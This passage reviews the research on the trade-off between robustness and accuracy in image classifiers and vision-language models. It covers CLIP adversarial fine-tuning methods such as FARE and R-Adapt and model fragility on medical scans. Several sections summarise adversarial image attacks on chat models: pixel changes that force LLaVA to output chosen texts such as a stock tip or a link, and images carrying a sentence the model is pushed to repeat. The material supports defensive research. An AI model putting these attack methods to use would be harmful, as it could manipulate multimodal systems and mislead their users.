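As the weight increases, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and reduces clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and reduces clean accuracy by another 5. A developer who expects few attacks might therefore choose a low weight. The robust accuracy figures come from one type of attack, and a stronger one would probably lower them.

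On MNIST, the same increase from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because recognising digits is an easier task.

A classifier could in principle have no errors of either kind, so the equation doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness must conflict. They conflict in the segment example because a permitted change can move a number into a segment with a different correct label. With images, the correct label usually stays the same. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a change of 8/255 in each colour value, so a classifier that keeps answering "cat" is both consistent and correct.

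### Too few training examples

The loss may instead arise because training sets are too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a two-class problem where one training example is enough for high clean accuracy but not for high robust accuracy. Each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and every example also contains a lot of random noise.

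Suppose there are 10,000 features and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple classifier can use the values of one labelled example as its weights, reversing their signs if the example belongs to class −1. It classifies a new example by multiplying each value by the matching weight and adding up the results. With more training examples, it averages the weights from each. An attacker may shift each feature by 0.25.

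| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 47% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | about 93% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On a new example, the noise largely cancels out. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift each input value in the direction that counts against the correct class. A weight that is pure noise helps the attacker as much as one that carries information. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the weights, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

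Schmidt and colleagues proved that, unless the budget is very small, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d, where ε is the budget and d is the number of features. No learning method can do much better on this problem. Doubling the budget requires about four times as many examples, and doubling an image's width and height requires about twice as many. The formula contains unknown constants, so it doesn't give the number of photographs a real model needs.

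Their experiments show a similar pattern. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving after far fewer training examples than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of the test images.

MNIST is an exception because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A network that rounds each pixel to black or white removes small perturbations. When Schmidt and colleagues built such a step into their network, it needed far fewer examples to become robust on MNIST. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Good results on MNIST, including the small loss of accuracy with TRADES, are therefore weak evidence about photographs.

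Schmidt and colleagues explain why robust accuracy needs more data, but not why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that adding correctly labelled examples can increase a model's errors on other inputs. Their explanation applies even to a model that multiplies each of three inputs by a weight and adds the results.

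Suppose the correct weights for the first two inputs are 1 and 0. The only training example has zero for both inputs, so it contains no information about their weights. When several sets of weights fit the data, the training method chooses the smallest, so it sets both to 0. Suppose we add a second example in which these two inputs are 1, the third is 0, and the correct answer is 1. The two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. This brings the first weight closer to its correct value but moves the second further away.

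Whether the model improves overall depends on which input varies more in practice. Suppose the inputs vary independently around zero, with average squares of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The average squared error then rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75, even though the added example was correct. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples in a similar way. With enough varied data, only the right weights would fit, so adding correct examples would no longer increase the error.

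In line with this explanation, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank with more training images. They then used an ordinarily trained model to label 500,000 unlabelled images and added these to the training data.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
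| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained model and of a TRADES model. Between models trained on the same images, the loss in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points. The extra images needed no human labels, but somebody still had to collect them, and large collections of web images often include personal pictures.

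More data doesn't always narrow the gap between robust and standard models. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had very few examples, particularly on MNIST, but reduced it when they had many. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) also argues that extra data can widen the gap.

These findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues describe work by Min and others, who studied a simplified problem. They found that when a model is trained to resist a weak attack, the loss of accuracy first grows with the amount of data, then shrinks and finally disappears. If the attack is strong enough to change the true label, the loss persists however much data there is. Experiments with different amounts of data could therefore give opposite results. But Min and others tested the pattern only in simulations, so it may not hold for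 photographs.

### Whether real images force a trade-off

Human vision shows that a robust classifier can be accurate, but not that it can match the most accurate fragile one. The perturbations are too small for people to notice, so a person gives the same answer before and after the change. Raghunathan and colleagues conclude that a robust and accurate classifier exists, namely a human. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some tests, possibly because the models use fragile clues that people ignore. On ImageNet, for example, Itazuri and colleagues cite error rates of 5.1% for people and 3.57% for a leading network, with five guesses allowed per image.

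In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value. If every pair of images with different labels is separated by more than twice the largest change allowed to any colour value, no allowed changes can make two such images identical.

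| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. All four ratios are well above 2, and the distances between test images and training images with different labels are even larger.

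Yang and colleagues then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are this far apart. On the 0–255 scale, the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes is about 54, and the attacker's budget is 8. An altered cat picture is therefore at most 8 from the original and at least 46 from every picture of another class. A classifier that chooses the class of the nearest picture would still label it a cat. If these datasets represent the images a model will be given, the classes don't overlap, and the data doesn't make a trade-off necessary.

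This undermines the Tsipras example as an explanation for accuracy losses on these datasets. In that example, random noise makes the two classes overlap, so even the best possible classifier gets some inputs wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on image data comes from current training methods and isn't inherent.

However, the distances in a sample are weak evidence about all possible images. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the Tsipras problem, which has 10,000 weak features, any two examples from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The attacker may shift each feature by only 0.06, so the sample would look very well separated, yet no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results on other images.

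The proof also assumes that the classifier has access to every possible picture in each class, whereas a real classifier has only its training set. A new photograph of a cat may be far from every training picture of a dog but even further from every training picture of a cat, so choosing the class of the nearest picture gives the wrong answer.

Even if a trade-off isn't necessary, it remains common in practice. In Yang and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained model correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images. An ordinary model reached 93.8% on the same test images. Under attack, the adversarially trained model's accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. It had learned to classify its training images robustly, but much of that robustness didn't carry over to new ones.

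Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this loss of accuracy with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. With TRADES on the house numbers, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout still gave a higher clean accuracy, 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of their most robust model was 9 points below that of an ordinary model.

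Robust learning still needs more data when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives the example of two groups of points on a plane. Many straight lines separate the groups, but if the attacker's budget is as large as the gap allows, only one line runs far enough from both. To find it, a learner needs examples from the edges of the groups, and a small sample may contain none. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that classifiers that stay robust on new images are hard to learn, and stresses the importance of training set size.

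Model size may also matter. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, because the decision boundary it must learn can be more complicated. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a related argument by Nakkiran, who attributes the loss of accuracy to models that are too simple to be both robust and accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, since modern networks are flexible enough to memorise images with random labels.

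## How much accuracy robustness costs in vision-language models

FARE, a widely used method for hardening CLIP's vision encoder, lowered CLIP's average classification accuracy from 73.1% to 61.1% when used to train the encoder to resist image changes of up to 4/255. The chat model LLaVA lost about 6 points on ordinary questions about pictures when it used the hardened encoder. Papers on newer methods report smaller losses, but some of their robustness figures probably come from tests with weak attacks.

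Training CLIP from scratch on altered images takes a lot of computing power. Most researchers instead use adversarial fine-tuning, which briefly applies adversarial training to an already trained model. They usually change only the vision encoder, so developers can put the new encoder in a chat model and keep its existing language model.

### How TeCoA and FARE work

Mao and others introduced TeCoA, the first such method for CLIP, in 2022. It uses the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and their labels:

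1. Turn each category name into a sentence such as "A photo of a cat" and compute its text embedding.
2. Take a labelled photograph and search for the permitted change that most reduces the match with the correct label.
3. Adjust the vision encoder so that the altered photograph matches the correct label again.

The loss is

L = −log [ exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) ]

where sₖ is the cosine similarity between the altered image and label k, and y is the correct label. It is low when the image is much more similar to the correct label than to the other 999.

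*Robust CLIP*, the paper that introduced FARE, points out two problems with this. The encoder only has to keep ImageNet's categories apart, so training can distort its embeddings of anything else. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of an embedding. Suppose the original encoder produces (3, 4) for a picture and the fine-tuned one produces (6, 8). They point in the same direction, so TeCoA's loss is the same for both. But a chat model passes the numbers themselves to its language model, which was trained on embeddings of the original size.

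FARE uses neither labels nor text. It trains the encoder to give an altered image the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one:

L(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

Here x is the original image, z is an altered version, φ is the encoder being trained and φ_orig is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. In the example, (6, 8) would have a loss of 3² + 4² = 25, while (3.3, 3.6) would have a loss of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

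The permitted changes to an image include leaving it as it is, so a loss of zero would mean that the new encoder produced the same output as the old one for every training image. FARE could then make a model robust without reducing its accuracy. In practice the loss stays above zero, and the encoder is a compromise between robustness and accuracy.

### What they cost

The table shows the average over 13 classification test sets, none of which the researchers used for fine-tuning. Each method has two versions, fine-tuned with different budgets.

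| Encoder | Budget in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The next table shows how well LLaVA-1.5 answered questions from VQAv2 with the same encoders. The researchers didn't retrain any other part of LLaVA.

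| Encoder in LLaVA | Budget in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

TeCoA and FARE are the baselines from 2022 to 2024 that newer methods try to beat. FARE loses less clean accuracy than TeCoA at either budget and is about as robust, except in classification at 4/255, where the FARE version trained at 2/255 is less robust. Fine-tuning for two passes through ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, even with a ten-step search for every image.

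Whether FARE raises overall accuracy depends on the share of images that an attacker has altered. At 4/255, the stronger version lowers LLaVA's accuracy by 6.2 points on ordinary images and raises it by 30.5 points on attacked ones. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than 6.2 / (6.2 + 30.5), or about 17%, of the images are attacked. For the milder version, the threshold is about 11%. Few services are likely to face attacks that often, so the main reason to use FARE is the harm that a single successful attack could do.

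The hardened model is much better at resisting attacks that try to dictate its output. The researchers tried to make LLaVA produce six specific texts, including a call to sell stocks and a link to a website, using 25 pictures for each. With the original encoder, all 150 attempts succeeded at perturbation sizes of both 2/255 and 4/255. None succeeded with the encoders fine-tuned at 4/255. An attacker can still make the hardened model answer wrongly on most pictures but can no longer choose what it says, at least with this attack.

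The milder version of FARE is enough against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo, another chat model built on CLIP, reduced LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5. With the milder FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the altered pictures. This protection may not last, because the hardened encoders are public and an attacker can use them to alter pictures instead.

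### Where the losses fall

The average loss hides large differences between subjects. The table compares clean accuracy for the original encoder and the versions fine-tuned at 4/255.

| Test set | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalTech (common objects) | 83.3% | 78.4% | 84.7% |
| STL-10 (ten common categories) | 99.3% | 93.4% | 96.0% |
| Cars (makes and models) | 77.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% |
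| Flowers (species) | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| FGVC (aircraft types) | 31.8% | 11.8% | 22.0% |
| EuroSAT (land use in satellite images) | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

FARE barely reduces accuracy on tasks like telling a chair from a piano. It lowers accuracy by 14 to 21 points on car models and flower species, which often differ only in small details, and it makes the encoder nearly useless for satellite images. Developers should therefore measure the loss on the kind of images they work with.

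Accuracy also falls on questions about text in images. On TextVQA, which tests this, FARE reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 37.1% to 27.6%, a relative drop of about a quarter, compared with only a twelfth on VQAv2. TeCoA reduced LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy by 44%. This fits the evidence that adversarial training makes classifiers less responsive to fine detail.

The hardened models also reported more objects that were not in the image. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is present, and its score falls when the model misses objects or reports absent ones. LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. On science questions with images, FARE lowered the score by only about 2 points, perhaps because those answers depend less on the image.

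All these figures are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show whether accuracy drops more for some categories or for pictures of some groups of people.

### Richer text and more natural training data

One way to reduce the accuracy lost to robustness is to train the encoder on more than category names. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet picture in about 50 words. Their method, QT-AFT, then trains CLIP to keep the embedding of an altered image close to both the original embedding, as in FARE, and the picture's description.

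On a smaller CLIP, with a budget of 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 51.6% clean and 25.8% robust accuracy, compared with 50.3% and 22.4% for FARE. Replacing the descriptions with category names gave 49.7% and 23.3%, so most of the gain comes from the descriptions. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points. Words such as "striped" or "round" may help because they also apply to objects outside ImageNet.

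On a larger CLIP, QT-AFT improved clean accuracy from 54.5% to 57.2%, but its robust accuracy was slightly lower than FARE's, at 24.7% against 25.5%. FARE's lead comes from one test set, PCAM, which contains microscope images of lymph nodes that the model has to classify as showing a tumour or not. FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM both with and without the attack. With two possible answers, a model that gives the same one for every image would score about that, and no attack could lower its score, so an encoder can gain robust accuracy by becoming useless at a task. QT-AFT scored 60.7% on the unaltered images and 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT's average robust accuracy is 24.3% and FARE's is 23.5%.

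Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found a weakness in the altered images that TeCoA trains on. They altered pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to sentences of the form "A photo of a dog", and succeeded every time. But when they compared the same pictures with fuller descriptions of each animal, only 64.8% had become less similar. With a measure that also compares parts of the picture, the figure was 28.6%. Many of the changes evidently depended on the wording of one sentence and left the encoder's broader match between image and animal intact.

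Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFT, searches for changes that reduce the match with several descriptions at once. A language model writes the descriptions, and a filter discards those that don't fit the category. They report that SAFT raised robust accuracy by at least 3.85% on average over earlier methods and had the second-highest clean accuracy of the methods they compared.

A different approach is to change the training data. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to CLIP's original training method of matching web images with their captions. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection scraped from the web. It alters the images to break the matches within each batch, and trains the vision encoder to restore those matches.

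The table gives averages over 14 test sets for a small CLIP. All the methods used a budget of 1/255, which is much easier to resist than 4/255, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. TGA-ZSR extends TeCoA by guiding the encoder's attention towards the parts of the picture that match the label. The method in the last row adds two penalties that keep the encoder's outputs from drifting too far.

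| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP beats TeCoA on both clean and robust accuracy. FARE keeps more clean accuracy than AdvFLYP, losing only 2.6 points here, but is much less robust. The choice of penalty involves a smaller version of the same trade-off. A penalty on changes to the embeddings raised clean accuracy by about 3 points and barely affected robustness, while a penalty on changes to the matching probabilities added 2.5 points of robust accuracy and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

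TGA-ZSR shows that testing against a single attack can be misleading. It looks like one of the best methods under PGD, a common attack that raises the loss in small steps, but it has no robustness under AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks.

### Changing only the first layers

Nie and colleagues asked which part of a hardened encoder makes it robust. They replaced the original CLIP's layers one after another, starting at the input, with the corresponding layers from FARE. After each replacement they attacked the combined model at 4/255 on Caltech256, a set of photographs of common objects.

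The original model's robust accuracy was 0%. Replacing only the first layer, which turns image patches into lists of numbers, raised it to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention layer as well, where the patches first exchange information, raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little.

FARE's first layer responds more to broad shapes and less to fine detail, so it filters out much of an adversarial perturbation before it can spread to later layers. The first attention layer has almost stopped responding to the image. Its output for an ordinary photograph had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to its output for a blank white image, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

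On ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning, replacing the early layers made the model more robust and less accurate, so part of the trade-off arises there. On photographs of flowers, which FARE had not trained on, replacing more of the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the deeper layers overfitting, or adapting too closely, to ImageNet. If so, some of the lost accuracy brings no gain in robustness.

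Their method, R-Adapt, keeps all of CLIP's original weights and makes two additions. A filter slightly blurs the image before it enters the encoder. The output h of the first attention layer is then mixed with a fixed set of numbers A, which is the same for every picture:

new output = αA + βh

In R-Adapt⁺, the best-performing version, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, so most of what the next layer receives no longer depends on the image. The rest of the image information reaches the deeper layers through a connection that bypasses the attention layer. R-Adapt⁺ adjusts A using 2,000 altered images, while FARE uses 1.28 million. A simple version takes A from the original CLIP's response to a white image and needs no training.

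The table shows averages over 16 test sets. APGD-CE and Square are two of AutoAttack's components.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | PGD at 4/255 | APGD-CE at 4/255 | Square at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% | 63.3% |

R-Adapt⁺ reportedly beats FARE by 10.8 points in clean accuracy and 4.4 points in robust accuracy, but the robust accuracy gain is measured only under APGD-CE. It is fairer to compare each model's lowest robust accuracy in the table, which is 52.8% for FARE and 53.5% for R-Adapt⁺, a gap of only 0.7 points.

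The attacks in this study also seem weak. FARE lost only 3.4 points under APGD-CE, whereas *Robust CLIP* reports that FARE lost almost half its accuracy at the same budget. Those averages cover different test sets, but SUN397, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, allows a closer comparison. Nie and colleagues report 47.8% clean and 45.4% robust accuracy for TeCoA on SUN397, while Waseda and colleagues report 47.6% and 16.4%. The clean figures suggest very similar models, so the 29-point difference in robust accuracy probably comes from the attacks.

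The gain in clean accuracy is large and doesn't depend on the attack, but it varies between datasets. In one comparison, the two additions together reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 80.6% on photographs of food, but only from 88.1% to 86.9% on Caltech256.

R-Adapt also works on chat models with newer encoders. Nie and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL, whose encoder doesn't come from CLIP, with image changes of up to 16/255 meant to make it mistake one object for another. Its descriptions named the right object 28.7% of the time without the defence and 76.7% with it. Both versions scored 100% on unaltered pictures, so the test can't reveal a small loss of accuracy. It also only covers identifying a single object in a photograph, and blurring would be more likely to harm a model that has to read small print.

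### Adversarial pre-training and longer reasoning

Fine-tuning is meant to make an encoder robust after it has learned from unaltered pictures. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang and others, 2025) instead uses adversarial training from the start. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project's chat model, Delta2-LLaVA, went through adversarial training twice, first when CLIP learned from web-scale data and again when LLaVA learned to answer questions about pictures.

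Under attack at 4/255, Delta2-LLaVA answered 61.0% of the VQAv2 questions correctly, twice the 30.5% for LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder. McDonald and colleagues compare only scores under attack, which don't directly show how much accuracy the model lost on ordinary pictures. But its clean accuracy must be at least 61.0%. If the test questions were equally hard, Delta2-LLaVA lost at most about 13.5 points from the original LLaVA's 74.5%, and its accuracy under attack was close to the stronger FARE version's clean accuracy of 68.3%.

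This suggests that much of the trade-off comes from adding robustness late and with little computation. Adding it during pre-training would take far more. Even a one-step search for a harmful change roughly doubles the computation for each training image, and pre-training involves billions of image views, compared with a few million in FARE's fine-tuning. Only a few organisations could afford to do this for each new model.

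Developers can let a model reason for longer without retraining it. Zaremba and others found that this helped language models resist many text attacks, but helped much less with images. On a set of pictures altered to fool Google's Bard, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against OpenAI's o1, and still 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level shown.

McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning can only help if the model still extracts enough information from the picture to reason about. When they let InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, reason for longer about the same set of altered pictures, its accuracy improved little. After they hardened its vision encoder with FARE's method, longer reasoning improved its accuracy considerably.

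In one example, the picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The ordinary model mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout, and gave the wrong answer. More reasoning did not help the ordinary model because it was working from a false description.

A second experiment tested whether a warning would make the models harder to attack. The researchers showed three versions of LLaVA a picture containing an insulting sentence and told the models to ignore any text in it. They also altered the pixels by up to 16/255 to make each model repeat the sentence. They measured how hard this was by the attack's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to repeat the sentence.

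| Model | Loss without the warning | Loss with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| LLaVA with FARE | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning clearly helped only the most robust model. The figures are averages of two runs, and those for LLaVA varied a lot between runs, so the apparent harm from the warning could be chance. The results agree with Saxena and colleagues' finding that a "thinking" model loses its advantage when strong upsampling degrades the image. Reasoning also requires extra computation for every question, whereas adversarial training requires it only once.

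### Robustness to new data

CLIP was known for handling unaltered pictures from new sources unusually well, and Fang and others investigated why in 2022. They considered the size and diversity of the training set, the use of captions and the matching method, and concluded that the diversity of the training images was the main cause. This agrees with older evidence from image classifiers.

Fine-tuning can undo this advantage, even without adversarial images. A company that trains CLIP on its own product photographs will usually make it more accurate on those photographs and less accurate on images from other sources. Adversarial fine-tuning carries the same risk. Xing and colleagues tested clean accuracy on ImageNet and four related sets. PMG-AFT extends TeCoA with a penalty for outputs that differ from the original CLIP's.

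| Test set | Original CLIP | PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on ImageNet | AdvFLYP with penalties, fine-tuned on web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 61.7% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 65.1% | 59.9% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 39.5% | 36.9% | 37.1% |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and settings) | 33.3% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 29.7% | 12.3% | 13.3% |

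PMG-AFT raised accuracy on ImageNet but cut it by more than half on ImageNet-A, even though the perturbation budget was only 1/255. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would miss this loss. The result supports Jia and colleagues' finding that hardened versions of CLIP do worse than standard CLIP on photographs like those in ImageNet-A. It is stronger evidence than theirs because it compares the same model before and after fine-tuning.

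Training on web data barely reduced these losses, so ImageNet's narrow range of pictures can't be the only cause. Difficult photographs may require fine details that a hardened encoder discards. Comparing these models with one fine-tuned on unaltered versions of the same pictures would show how much of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself.

Wortsman and others proposed a simple remedy for ordinary fine-tuning in 2021. It averages the weights of the model before and after:

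θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 afterwards, α = 0.5 gives 0.25. The averaged model is the same size as the original, so running it takes no extra computation. In their tests, averaging recovered much of the accuracy on new kinds of pictures and kept most of the gains on the fine-tuning task. They designed it for new data, not for attacks. Averaging a hardened encoder with the original would probably restore some clean accuracy, but it could also restore the original's weaknesses, so a developer would have to repeat the attacks on the averaged model.

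## What fragile models do in medicine, driving and computer use

Researchers have tested vision-language models on medical scans, traffic scenes and computer screens, where a wrong answer can injure someone or expose private data. Nearly all of these tests use stored images or simulations, so they measure how often models fail but not how often the failures harm anyone.

Most of the evidence concerns medicine. A scan is health data, which European law specially protects, and a model's mistake could leave a patient's cancer untreated. Usually only a doctor who looks at the scan can notice the mistake.

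### Poor-quality and processed scans

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on medical images with 40 kinds of corruption. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur and compression. The other 28 imitate faults of particular imaging methods, such as the streaks that metal causes on CT scans. The models answered questions, wrote captions and marked the location of findings, with 500 examples for each task.

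To locate a finding, the model draws a box around it. The answer counts as correct if the overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, for this task. The general models in the table had no extra training.

| Task | Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
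|---|---|---|---|
| Locating findings | MedGemma | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Locating findings | MedGemma 1.5 | 69.2% | 29.0% |
| Answering questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.0% | 30.9% |
| Answering questions | GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | about 44% |

Gemini was the most accurate model on questions about the original images, but it also lost the most accuracy when the images were degraded. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy on clean images would get worse results on poor scans than with GPT-4o mini. MedGemma lost only 3.1 points on questions but 43 points on locating findings, so a model's stability on one task is weak evidence of its stability on another.

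The size of Gemini's loss is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Gemini lost 36.1 points, GPT-4o mini about 6 and each of the three medical models at least 3.1, an average of at least 10 points across the five models. But the paper also reports that the most harmful corruptions for questions, two kinds of blur, reduced accuracy by only about 8 points. The worst corruptions can't reduce accuracy by less than the average corruption does, so the two figures must come from different calculations.

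Captions lost less than 0.02 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many word sequences a caption shares with a reference text. This is only slightly reassuring, because a caption that puts a tumour in the left lung instead of the right shares nearly all its words with the correct one.

Cui and colleagues blame fine-tuning for the large losses on locating findings. However, they fine-tuned models only for that task, so the cause could also be the task itself, which requires precise positions. Their tests on two models that outline organs and tumours are more informative, because they trained each model for the same task in several ways, including full fine-tuning and LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. General corruptions reduced one model's overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.051 after LoRA and by 0.019 after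 full fine-tuning. The other model lost 0.025 and 0.021. LoRA can therefore leave a model much more fragile than full fine-tuning does, but it doesn't always do so.

Hospital software also alters scans routinely, for example when it adjusts the contrast for a screen or compresses a file. *CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched for combinations of such changes that would mislead medical versions of CLIP while leaving the scan looking plausible. The accuracy of one of these models, Rad-CLIP, fell from 85.5% to 28.0% on chest X-rays, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The search used the correct answer for each scan to choose settings that led the model away from it, so 28.0% is a worst case and not an estimate for an ordinary hospital.

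Chen and colleagues also asked chat models to check whether the scans were technically sound. The commercial models were reliable on the original scans but often failed to flag the altered ones, and the medical models were poor at the task altogether. A hospital therefore can't rely on a second model to catch scans that would mislead the first.

### The same evidence, a different diagnosis

A model can change its diagnosis even when nobody has altered the scan. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) tested four models on brain scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that had spread from elsewhere in the body. Laboratory tests on tissue had confirmed every diagnosis.

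A brain MRI scan is a series of images, each showing one slice. The models received all the slices and could answer "glioblastoma", "metastasis" or "unsure". The researchers then repeated the test with the slices in reverse order, and again with the names of the two diagnoses swapped in the instructions, neither of which affects the medical evidence.

They used two types of scan. For the first, the patient receives a contrast agent that makes the active tumour stand out. The second, called T2, shows the swelling around the tumour.

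| Model | Scan | Accuracy | Answer changed, slices reversed | Answer changed, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contrast | 80.0% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T2 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Contrast | 72.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | T2 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Contrast | 60.0% | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T2 | 45.6% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
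| MedGemma-27B | Contrast | 63.6% | 23.9% | 59.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | T2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 67.8% |

MedGemma, the only medical model in the group, was by far the least stable. All four models were less accurate on T2 scans and changed their answers more often there when the slices were reversed. Always answering "glioblastoma" would be correct half the time, and three of the models did about that well or slightly worse on T2, partly because "unsure" counted as an error. Many of their changes may therefore be switches between two guesses.

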